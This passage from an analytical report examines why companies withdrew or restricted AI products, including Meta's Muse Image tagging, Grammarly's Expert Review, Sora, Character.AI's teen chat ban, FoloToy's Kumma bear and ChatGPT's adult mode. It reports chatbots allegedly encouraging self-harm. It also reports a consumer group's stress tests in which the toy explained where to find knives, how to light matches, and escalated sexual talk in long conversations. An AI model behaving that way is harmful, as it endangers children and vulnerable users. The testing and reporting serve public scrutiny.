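Two other shared features could explain how quickly the owners gave way. All four products were free to try, so critics could produce their own evidence in minutes and publish it as a screenshot. Johnson and colleagues list public access to an algorithm and the visibility of criticism among the factors that affect whether its owner abandons it, and how soon. The owners also lost little by removing the products. Meta lost a demo, NEDA a small chatbot, and Google a one-day-old button and a page on a developers' site.

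Pi and colleagues found that tangible harm, which critics can trace to a particular system, helps a challenge succeed. Google Earth doesn't fit that pattern, because Google acted before anyone had identified a victim. But Pi and colleagues also describe professional groups that object before any harm has occurred, as the investigators who use Google Earth did. The investigators depended on the product for their work, so they had a reason to test it on the first day and the skill to show what was wrong. Their reliance may therefore have mattered more because it supplied expert critics than because it made the fakes more harmful.

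## People's names and faces used without consent: Grammarly, Sora and Muse Image

Unlike Google Earth's best-informed critics, who relied on the product, the critics in the next three cases objected because a product used their names, images or characters. Meta's image generator, Muse Image, let strangers make pictures out of people's Instagram photos. The writing assistant Grammarly gave editing advice under the names of real writers, and OpenAI's video app Sora produced clips of film characters and dead celebrities. Those affected included reporters, actors and film studios, who could make their objections heard. The companies changed course within days or weeks of the first complaints, though no law, court or regulator had ordered them to.

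### How tagging worked in Muse Image

Meta released Muse Image in its Meta AI assistant on 7 July 2026. The model can combine several photographs into one picture, such as a pet in a famous painting or a postcard made from a selfie and a holiday photo, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026).

Muse Image users could supply photographs of a person by adding the @-name of a public Instagram account to their request. The tool used pictures from that account to generate an image of the person in the scene the user described, which the user could download or post. TheWrap's *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* reported that this worked by default with every public account whose owner was over 18. The user did not have to know the person, and Meta did not tell the account holder before or afterwards. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?*,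 a reporter at the technology site CNET put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, and the colleague did not know until somebody told her.

Tagging is different from training. A company trains an image generator on a huge number of pictures, each of which slightly changes the model's internal numbers. When someone tags a photograph, the software passes it to the model for one request, and the model need not change. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a comment by a law firm, confuses the two by describing the complaint as one about training on public posts. When Meta ended tagging, people who objected to both got only part of what they wanted.

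Account holders could opt out, but only in Instagram's mobile app. According to Yona's *Meta's Muse AI Has Opted In Your Public Instagram Photos*, they had to open the menu from their profile, go to "Settings and activity" and then "Sharing and reuse", and turn off separate switches for posts and reels. This did not delete pictures that other people had already made. Yona also noted that Instagram may notify people when another account reuses their posts directly, so Meta had a way to tell people but did not use it for AI reuse. Under its policy, they would get no notice, according to Proton, which sells private email.

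### From launch to removal

The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to switch the setting off, and several news outlets published instructions. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advised its members and everyone else on Instagram to opt out. The union said only a clear and conspicuous opt-in would be acceptable and called the launch "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026).

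Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many Hollywood stars, asked Meta to "make protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception", Tubefilter (2026) reported. It also wanted artists to be able to set terms, monitor the use of their likeness and prevent endorsements they had not agreed to. The campaign group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. In the Washington Examiner's *Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts* (2026), Thorin Klosowski, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that people had been posting photos publicly for years and could not have had this use in mind when they joined.

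Meta first defended the feature by citing protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections did not address critics' objection to any image made without the person's permission. Alexandr Wang, who runs the Meta lab that built the model, sounded less certain and told Axios that the company was being "thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be".

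On the afternoon of 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta added a note to its announcement. It said it had meant to offer a creative tool and give people control, but had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark" and removed the feature. It also deleted the mention of tagging from the original text. SAG-AFTRA and CAA both praised the decision. Meta gave no reason other than public objection, which few companies in these cases have cited so plainly.

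CAA thanked Meta for removing "the Muse Image feature", but Meta removed only the tagging. The model stayed in Meta AI, in Instagram Stories and, in some countries, in WhatsApp, and Meta still planned to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. Users can still upload photographs for it to blend, so somebody could presumably save a stranger's picture and upload it, though this is slower than tagging. The extent of the tagging is unknown because, as the online advertising news site PPC Land pointed out, Meta disclosed neither the number of images nor the number of accounts they drew on.

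### Grammarly's Expert Review

Four months earlier, Grammarly had withdrawn a feature that used people's names. Its owner, Superhuman, had launched the feature, Expert Review, in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month. The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what they saw. After a user pressed the button, Grammarly displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared next to the user's text under her name. Clicking on one opened a longer suggestion, "inspired" by her, and a button to insert an example.

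A language model, not Angwin, wrote the comments, and Superhuman had not asked her or the other people it named, who included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, found a disclaimer that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement a few hundred words down a support page. Bonifield, in *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga*, also saw one in the side panel but described it as subtle, and noticed a checkmark beside each name that resembled a verified account's.

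Newton, a technology journalist whose own name the feature had used, tried it on a colleague's article about a protest. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, Grammarly suggested opening with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air". On another draft, it commented under the name of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades* and has often criticised the AI industry. Grammarly linked to sources, but Bonifield found that the links were often broken or led to unrelated pages.

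Expert Review drew little attention for seven months. On 4 March 2026 Wired reported that the feature was using the names of dead professors, and two days later The Verge reported that it was using the names of Verge staff. When The Verge asked whether Superhuman had considered notifying people, a vice-president replied that the experts appeared because their work was "publicly available and widely cited". As a first concession, the company let people opt out by email. On 11 March it switched the feature off, and its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised.

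Angwin sued in a federal court in New York the same day, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Superhuman had used without consent, a group she estimated at hundreds or more. *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Mehrotra said the company had announced the removal before Angwin filed, that the feature had been used very little and that her claims were without merit. If he is right about the order, the suit did not cause the withdrawal. But Superhuman could have expected a lawsuit after putting hundreds of people's names into a paid product, and this may be why it went from offering an opt-out to shutting the feature down within a day or two.

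Newton admitted that the difference between Expert Review and an ordinary chatbot was narrower than he would like. Anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a text the way he would, and its owner won't ask his permission or pay him. Superhuman went further by choosing the names itself and displaying them beside the advice in a product it sold. In an interview with Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, Mehrotra argued that Grammarly had merely attributed suggestions to the people whose work lay behind them. Patel, whose name Grammarly had also used, answered that he had never said anything like the advice attributed to him. Patel had the better argument, since attribution means crediting people with things they actually said.

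A version with consent is possible, but it takes work. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, which contracts with scholars and uses their own words in conversations with readers. At that rate, 300 experts would have to record 9,000 hours, while Superhuman could add a name to its list with almost no work.

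### Sora's rules for characters, the living and the dead

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Its rules for using living people's faces were stricter than Muse Image's. Faces were opt-in, so users could record themselves to create a "cameo" and decide whether others could put it in their videos. Copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners had told OpenAI to exclude them, and historical figures could appear without anybody's permission.

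Film studios objected to Sora's rule on characters as soon as the app came out. SAG-AFTRA said the rule "threatens the economic foundation of our entire industry", according to TheWrap, which compared it with the default in Muse Image. The comparison is loose, because the union was complaining about copyrighted work, and Sora's rule on living people's faces was stricter than Muse Image's. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the owners of characters more detailed control, closer to the opt-in for faces, but warned that some videos would get through that should not.

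The opt-in for living people also failed to block some early videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed to appear. On 20 October, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, CAA and OpenAI issued a joint statement about stronger safeguards.

The dead could not record a cameo, so they had less protection than the living. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI restricted such videos only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). On 16 October, the company and King's estate announced that Sora had paused videos of him. OpenAI maintained that people had a free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but it let representatives of the recently dead opt them out, an arrangement the studios had just rejected.

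### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was "saying goodbye to the Sora app". It gave no reason in the message. Disney, which had agreed in December to license its characters to Sora, said OpenAI had decided "to shift its priorities elsewhere". Public anger, cost, falling use and a change of strategy are all plausible causes.

Of these possible causes, public anger is the weakest as a direct cause. The loudest complaints came in October, and OpenAI responded with limits. In November Public Citizen asked it to withdraw Sora's video model, but the company kept the app running for another four months. Meanwhile, Disney, one of the largest owners of characters, had agreed to become a partner and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. If OpenAI had been giving in to Hollywood, it probably would not have waited until Disney was about to invest.

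The evidence for the other three explanations is better. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, and in October 2025 Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, wrote that the economics were unsustainable. Use was also falling. The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature* describes the cameos as a viral hit in which interest "faded fast", and the analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads fell 45 percent in January. In the weeks before the closure, OpenAI's managers told staff to drop side projects and focus on coding tools and business customers. The company also shelved a planned adult mode for ChatGPT in the same week as Sora.

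These causes reinforced one another, since a company that wants its computers for something else has an obvious reason to cut an expensive app with a shrinking audience. The outcry may have contributed indirectly. Early Sora videos spread partly because they showed famous characters and dead celebrities, so the limits could have hastened the decline. However, novelty apps often fade without such limits, and no published figures separate the two effects. The closure was probably a business decision, whereas the October restrictions were reversals under public pressure.

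### What the law offered the people concerned

In the United States, people's control over commercial use of their names and faces comes mainly from state right-of-publicity laws. In a New York Times essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin counted at least 25 states with such statutes. New York requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade, and California has a similar rule.

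| What the product used | Rule at launch | First change after criticism | Strongest legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly: writers' names | Included without notice or any way out | Opt-out within a week of the first report, then removal | State publicity law, because the names appeared in a paid product |
| Sora: film characters | Opt-out | Promise of tighter control after 3 days | Copyright |
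| Sora: dead public figures | Nobody's permission needed | Pause for King after 16 days | Publicity rights that survive death, in some states |
| Muse Image: faces on Instagram | Opt-out | Tagging removed after 3 days | Little for ordinary users |

The writers in the Grammarly case had a strong claim because Superhuman used their names in a service it sold. The company could still argue that it was truthful with customers, since it included a disclaimer and used the word "inspired". The New York rule Angwin relied on covers only living people, so it would not help Carl Sagan's heirs.

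King's estate was in an unusually strong legal position. In a 1982 case about plastic busts of King, Georgia's supreme court recognised that his right of publicity survived his death. California protects a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. Both protections must leave room for satire and commentary, so a court might have allowed some of the videos. The estate got the pause by agreement, so no court had to decide. Film studios had copyright, which ordinarily requires others to ask permission first, and could afford to enforce it.

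An Instagram user whose colleague made a picture of them as a pirate had much less legal protection. The colleague was neither advertising nor trading, so the user would have to show that Meta was using their face for trade by offering the tool. Muse Image was free for everyday use, although heavier users could pay. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, so it would not apply to a pirate costume. European users would have had more protection, and The Decoder judged that the feature would probably not have survived the stricter data protection rules there.

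People can also sue under the Illinois biometric law that Facebook's users had relied on. On 4 September 2026, residents of Illinois and California brought a proposed class action against Meta, according to their lawyers' press release (Wexler Boley & Elgersma, 2026). They allege that Meta trained Muse Image and an earlier generator on Facebook and Instagram photos without the consent that Illinois requires, and that it used such photos to develop face recognition for its smart glasses. Meta's removal of tagging does not address these claims, which are about training.

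The strength of people's legal claims does not explain how fast the companies moved. Ordinary Instagram users had the weakest claims in these cases, yet Meta removed the feature in three days. Their complaint was unusually well publicized because celebrities and their representatives shared it and anyone could verify it within minutes.

### Why the opt-outs gave people little control

An opt-out protects only people who hear that the feature exists, suspect that it includes them, find the control and use it before somebody else uses their name or face. Some people drop out at each step. Suppose that 1,000 Instagram users would have refused tagging if Meta had asked them. If 40 percent heard about the feature in the first three days, half of those found the switches and four in five of those turned them off, the opt-out would have protected 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 160 people. Strangers could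 still have tagged the other 840. These percentages are made up, but even generous ones leave many people exposed at the start, when curiosity about a new feature is greatest.

Professionals miss such settings too. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in a different AI tool, which had visibly deformed a bicycle in an advertisement. The advertisement ran on Instagram for about a week before REI's marketing team noticed, according to PPC Land. Unlike REI, which could see its own advertisement, someone whose face a stranger had used in a private chat could not see the image.

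Grammarly's opt-out was even weaker because nobody could look up the list of experts. Users could not choose a reviewer, so writers who wanted to check whether they were included had to paste in text and see which names appeared. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whom The Verge had found among the experts, tried many of her own articles and some fake ones but never got her own name. Some of the experts were dead and could not email to opt out.

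Only the account holder could change Meta's settings, but photographs often show other people. A friend in someone's wedding photos or a child in a parent's holiday pictures had no setting to turn off. People whose messages Recall saves from someone else's screen are in the same position.

An opt-out also makes it hard to learn what people want. If few object, the company may take this for approval, although those who stay silent include everyone who never heard of the feature. In a 2003 online experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42 percent of participants agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82 percent remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79 percent said yes when they had to choose with no default. The opt-out result was close to what people chose when asked. The anger in July suggests that this would not be true of letting strangers use people's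 faces, though nobody has run the experiment.

Meta's default can be defended. The photographs were already public, and anyone could have saved one and given it to another image generator. An opt-in would also have left users with few people to tag in the first weeks. PPC Land cites research by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, showing that eight of the ten social apps it studied enrolled users in AI training by default, so Meta was following common practice.

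Sora's cameos worked only with people who had agreed, and they were popular at launch. The consent requirement let friends put each other in silly videos but ruled out using strangers and unwilling celebrities, which critics of Muse Image feared most. Superhuman has accepted the same principle for any new version of Expert Review. Mehrotra wrote that experts would choose whether to take part, shape how the product represented their knowledge and control the business model.

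## Risks to children: Character.AI, an AI teddy bear and ChatGPT's adult mode

The writers and actors who objected to Expert Review and Muse Image were defending their own names and faces. Children rarely campaign against a product, and many enjoy talking to chatbots, so parents, campaigners, state officials and company staff objected on their behalf. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025. That month the toy maker FoloToy suspended sales of a talking teddy bear, and in March 2026 OpenAI shelved a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. No law, court or regulator had ordered any of these steps, although families were suing Character.AI over the deaths of two teenagers.

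### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Some imitate celebrities or cartoon figures, others claim to be therapists, and users can create their own. A language model writes each reply during the conversation, so nobody checks it before a child reads it.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021 and opened the app to the public in September 2022. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google kept from the public. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), they knew that Google had held LaMDA back over safety and left to sell something similar. These dates don't quite fit, because the complaint places Google's decision after a controversy in June 2022, when the founders already had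 their own company. But it also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything" and that a start-up could move faster.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to Newswav's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*. Two Texas families sued in December 2024 over harm to children aged 11 and 17. One family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and called killing one's parents a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. Other families also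 sued, including that of a second teenager who had died by suicide.

No court has decided whether the chatbots caused these harms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) noted that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health. A trial would have had to determine how much the chatbot contributed. But in May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's replies as constitutionally protected speech, which weakened the company's broadest defence.

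### The first safeguards

Character.AI introduced its safeguards for teenagers in stages, and announced the first two within days of a lawsuit.

| Date | Pressure at the time | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Announced limits on sexual conversations with minors the same day |
| December 2024 | The Texas lawsuit, filed on 9 December | Announced a separate model for teenagers, parental controls and other measures within three days |
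| March 2025 | Lawsuits still pending | Offered parents reports on their child's use |
| October 2025 | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry and warnings from state officials | Announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* pointed out the coincidence of dates in October 2024, and RetailWire's *Character.AI Releases New Safety Features After Facing Second Lawsuit* (2024) the one in December. A company can't build a separate model in three days, so Character.AI must have been working on that one before the Texas families sued. The lawsuits may therefore explain when the company announced its safeguards better than they explain why it developed them.

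The December model had narrower limits meant to stop romantic or suggestive exchanges, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The company also added notices about time spent, stronger disclaimers and better filters, according to Candid.Technology. All of this depended on knowing who was a teenager, and at that time the company largely relied on the date of birth users entered at sign-up.

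The reports to parents were also weak because teenagers controlled them. They covered the time a teenager spent on the app and the characters they talked to, but the teenager had to switch them on and could cut the parent off later, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). A child hiding an intense attachment to a chatbot had the most reason to leave them off.

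### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. In open-ended chat, a user can write anything and the character keeps replying for as long as the user likes. Until the deadline, users under 18 could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and less over the following weeks. They could still make videos and streams with the characters and use Stories, in which the user picks characters and a scenario and the software writes the scene.

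In its announcement, Character.AI cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter and called the change "the right thing to do", as quoted by The American Bazaar. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave Mashable a different account. He said he was responding not to specific safety concerns but to unanswered questions about the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers, and to OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. His denial is weak evidence, because admitting a specific danger could have helped the families in court.

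The legal threat had grown quickly. In August, attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and others, promising to use "every facet of our authority" to protect children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). In September, the FTC began asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children. On 28 October, the day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

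As with Facebook's face tagging, some of the public pressure came from people who were also suing. Garcia, who was suing Character.AI, testified to a Senate committee in September. Journalists added to the pressure. Nolan described BBC reporting on chatbots that imitated two dead British teenagers, and an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. Character.AI responded by taking down the Epstein character and several others. It also removed Disney's characters when Disney demanded it.

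Complaints about particular characters led to their removal, but each change to the rules for teenagers followed lawsuits and official inquiries. This suggests that legal exposure was the main cause of the restriction. Public anger about the deaths also gave officials a reason to act, so its effect can't be fully separated from that of legal exposure. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) likewise linked the decision to the lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers.

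The restriction also cost the company fairly little. Anand said fewer than 10 percent of its roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Teenagers are less likely than adults to pay for a subscription, and every reply used the company's computing time.

### How the app checks age

Character.AI built a model that estimates whether a user is an adult, based on the kinds of characters they choose to talk to and other information, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The company combines this with outside services such as Persona, which can check a selfie or an identity document, as Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported. This lets most adults carry on without showing a document, but the choice of characters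 is an uncertain clue, because plenty of adults like cartoon characters and a 16-year-old who wants to pass as an adult can avoid them.

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general claimed that children could still get into open-ended chat by entering a false date of birth. He also objected that Stories remained open to minors and could depict explicit relationships and violence. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that other states made similar points in an October filing in the company's bankruptcy case. Officials who are suing a company, or may sue it, are not neutral, so their claims are weaker evidence than a measured error rate would be.

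According to the states, people in the United States had created more than 21.6 million accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of these had a declared age under 18. That is just under 10 percent, which agrees with Anand's figure. Neither figure includes teenagers who had claimed to be adults, the users an age check most needs to find.

### Settlements, new laws and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired the founders. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms. The cases ended without a ruling on whether the product was defective, and such a ruling might have guided other companies.

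Kentucky sued the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot, and reported that some companies were already changing their practices in case of investigations. Pennsylvania's medical board took action in May over a character that had allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. It is therefore contested whether Character.AI's product is lawful, although the company adopted the restriction voluntarily.

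New laws on companion chatbots are less strict than Character.AI's own restriction. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are talking to a machine. California's took effect on 1 January 2026 and has similar rules. For users a company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue. Neither law bans open-ended chat with teenagers, so a company that has stopped offering it could bring it back and still comply.

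Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), but its finances were poor before the restriction. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. Losing teenage users may have reduced advertising revenue, but it would also have saved computing time.

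Forty attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect children in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). They wanted the buyer to limit open-ended chat for minors and use a better age check than a typed birthday. They warned that the existing restriction was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser".

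In early December Character.AI chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported only the cash price of $24.7 million, while the company's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the bid at over $32 million including other consideration. Investors had valued the business at $1 billion in 2023.

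The company said the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, but it can exclude only the minors it has identified. The states argued that it had probably recorded many children as adults between 2022 and 2025, when its age checks were weakest. The buyer would receive those accounts and their chat histories.

### FoloToy's Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 plush bear with a speaker inside, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. When a child talks to it, the toy sends the words to a language model over the internet and speaks the reply. In 2025 the bear used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, and FoloToy advertised the bear as a friend for "both kids and adults".

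Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested several AI toys marketed for children aged 3 to 12. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, brought up adult subjects, and kept some conversations going for between ten minutes and an hour. The toys' safeguards worked better in short conversations than in long ones. This fits how such models work, since each reply depends on everything that came before it, and the maker's opening instructions influence the replies less as the conversation grows.

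Kumma did worst. It suggested where to find knives in the home and explained how to light a match, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*. When a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in increasing detail and introduced others, including role play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

The researchers conceded that a child was unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. The sexual conversations therefore show how weak the toy's limits were more than they show what a typical child would hear. The answers about knives and matches are stronger evidence of risk, since a curious five-year-old might well ask about either.

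PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. The next day, PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy's access for breaking OpenAI's rules. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys and was conducting a safety audit. OpenAI's rules are not law, so this was a lawful withdrawal. But FoloToy had less choice than most companies, because the bear needed a language model to talk, and FoloToy could only get one with OpenAI's agreement or from a new supplier.

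FoloToy's audit lasted about a week. Before the end of November the company announced that it had reviewed and strengthened its safety modules and was gradually resuming sales. Futurism reported that FoloToy's website again offered OpenAI models, including some newer than GPT-4o. A week is enough time to change the bear's instructions, filters and model, but it is little time to test hour-long conversations, and the bear's failures had occurred mainly in long ones.

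R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed the suspension but called it "far from a systemic fix", according to Blaze Media's *AI-enabled teddy bear pulled off market*. Other AI toys stayed on sale. PIRG had shown that a small campaign group can stop a product within days by publishing transcripts, especially when the maker depends on a larger company with a reputation to protect. But PIRG had no power to keep the product off the market afterwards.

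### ChatGPT's adult mode

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On 16 September OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" and began building a system to predict users' ages, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025).

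Four weeks later, on 14 October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He argued that OpenAI had made its service too restrictive in trying to protect vulnerable people, and could now relax the rules safely. The principle was to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

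OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026 to improve age prediction, and in early March it postponed the launch again without giving a new date. Its engineers had trained the models to avoid explicit content and had the difficult task of getting them to produce it for adults without also producing illegal material, such as sexual content about children.

Some OpenAI employees doubted that adult mode fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity, and investors thought it risked the company's reputation for little profit, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by AFP in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). One former senior employee cited the project as a main reason for leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's outside advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan in January. They worried that users could become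 emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors could gain access.

On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision. Those effects were the advisers' main concern, which supports the view that their objections influenced the pause. But OpenAI also closed Sora that week as part of an effort to drop side projects, and an erotic chatbot was easy to cut. The two explanations are compatible, since the investors had weighed an expected public reaction against a modest gain and OpenAI needed its engineers elsewhere.

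ChatGPT's adult mode never launched, so it harmed no one, there were no screenshots of it, and no users lost a feature they had been using. The people who stopped it were mostly insiders who expected a backlash.

### What a small error rate means on a large service

OpenAI's system estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, including when they are active and how long they have had an account. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. OpenAI said the system performed in line with the rest of the industry, which may be true, but a typical error rate can still mean many mistakes.

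Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 million of them under 18. If its system mistakes 12 percent of the minors for adults, 6 million children get access to adult material. An error rate of 1 percent would still give access to 500,000.

The company can reduce this number by requiring more certainty before it treats anyone as an adult, but it will then mistake more adults for minors. The service has 450 million adult users, nine times as many as minors, so even a modest error rate among adults affects many people.

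| Illustrative setting | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | Minors admitted | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% | 2% | 6 million | 9 million |
| Middle | 5% | 6% | 2.5 million | 27 million |
| Strict | 1% | 20% | 500,000 | 90 million |

These rates are invented, apart from the 12 percent, but any system that guesses age from behaviour involves the same trade-off. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may use a chatbot in almost the same way, but the law treats them differently. Under the lenient setting, the system would label 53 million people as minors, of whom 9 million, about one in six, would be adults.

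Some of the admitted minors would never look for erotic content, so fewer would be exposed to it than were admitted. But the minors who most wanted the content would have a reason to behave like adults, which would raise the error rate among them. Better age prediction alone would not have solved OpenAI's problem.

### The case against the restrictions

The simplest way to avoid wrong guesses about age is to make everyone prove theirs, but privacy advocates have good reasons to object. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Some users had submitted these to prove their age. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed its restriction but told Nolan that the company had not explained how its checks would protect privacy. Advocates also questioned the checks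 in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

Estimating age from behaviour avoids collecting documents but requires the company to analyse what people do on the service. On Character.AI, that activity includes conversations about mental health, and the bankruptcy has shown that records of it can pass to a new owner. The attorneys general asked for both stronger age checks and stronger privacy protection. A buyer could provide both by checking documents and deleting them immediately, though users would have to trust it to do so.

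By shelving adult mode, OpenAI also denied all its adult users written erotica, which is generally legal for adults in the United States and sold in bookshops. It did so because it could not reliably keep out the minority of users who were children. This objection to the decision has limits, because no company has a duty to sell erotica and adults can find it elsewhere. The US Supreme Court also accepted some burden on adults in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages.

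The objection that concerns teenagers most directly is that the restriction took away something they relied on. Jain, who was on the families' side, warned of the psychological effect of "suddenly disabling access" for young people who had formed emotional dependencies. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated Character.AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers but said it might help with loneliness and could give some of them a place to talk without being judged. It considered the evidence for this shaky.

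Character.AI partly anticipated the problem by reducing chat time over four weeks, and Anand told Mashable that no backlash from users would change the decision. Other chatbot companies have been less firm when adult users protested against losing a companion. Teenagers had less leverage because they were a small share of users and few politicians would have argued for restoring their chats.

A teenager shut out of one service can also move to another. The companies the attorneys general had written to in August 2025 included the makers of two other companion apps, Chai and Replika. The restriction could have left some teenagers worse off if they moved to a service with weaker safeguards, but nobody has counted how many moved or where they went.

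Jain also complained that the features that make people depend on a chatbot work on adults too, and that Character.AI kept those features for everyone over 18. No age check can solve this problem.

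## When users objected to the removal: Replika and GPT-4o

Character.AI kept its restriction on teenagers, but two other companies gave way when adults protested losing something they were attached to. Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it for existing customers seven weeks later. OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026 and did not bring it back, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures.

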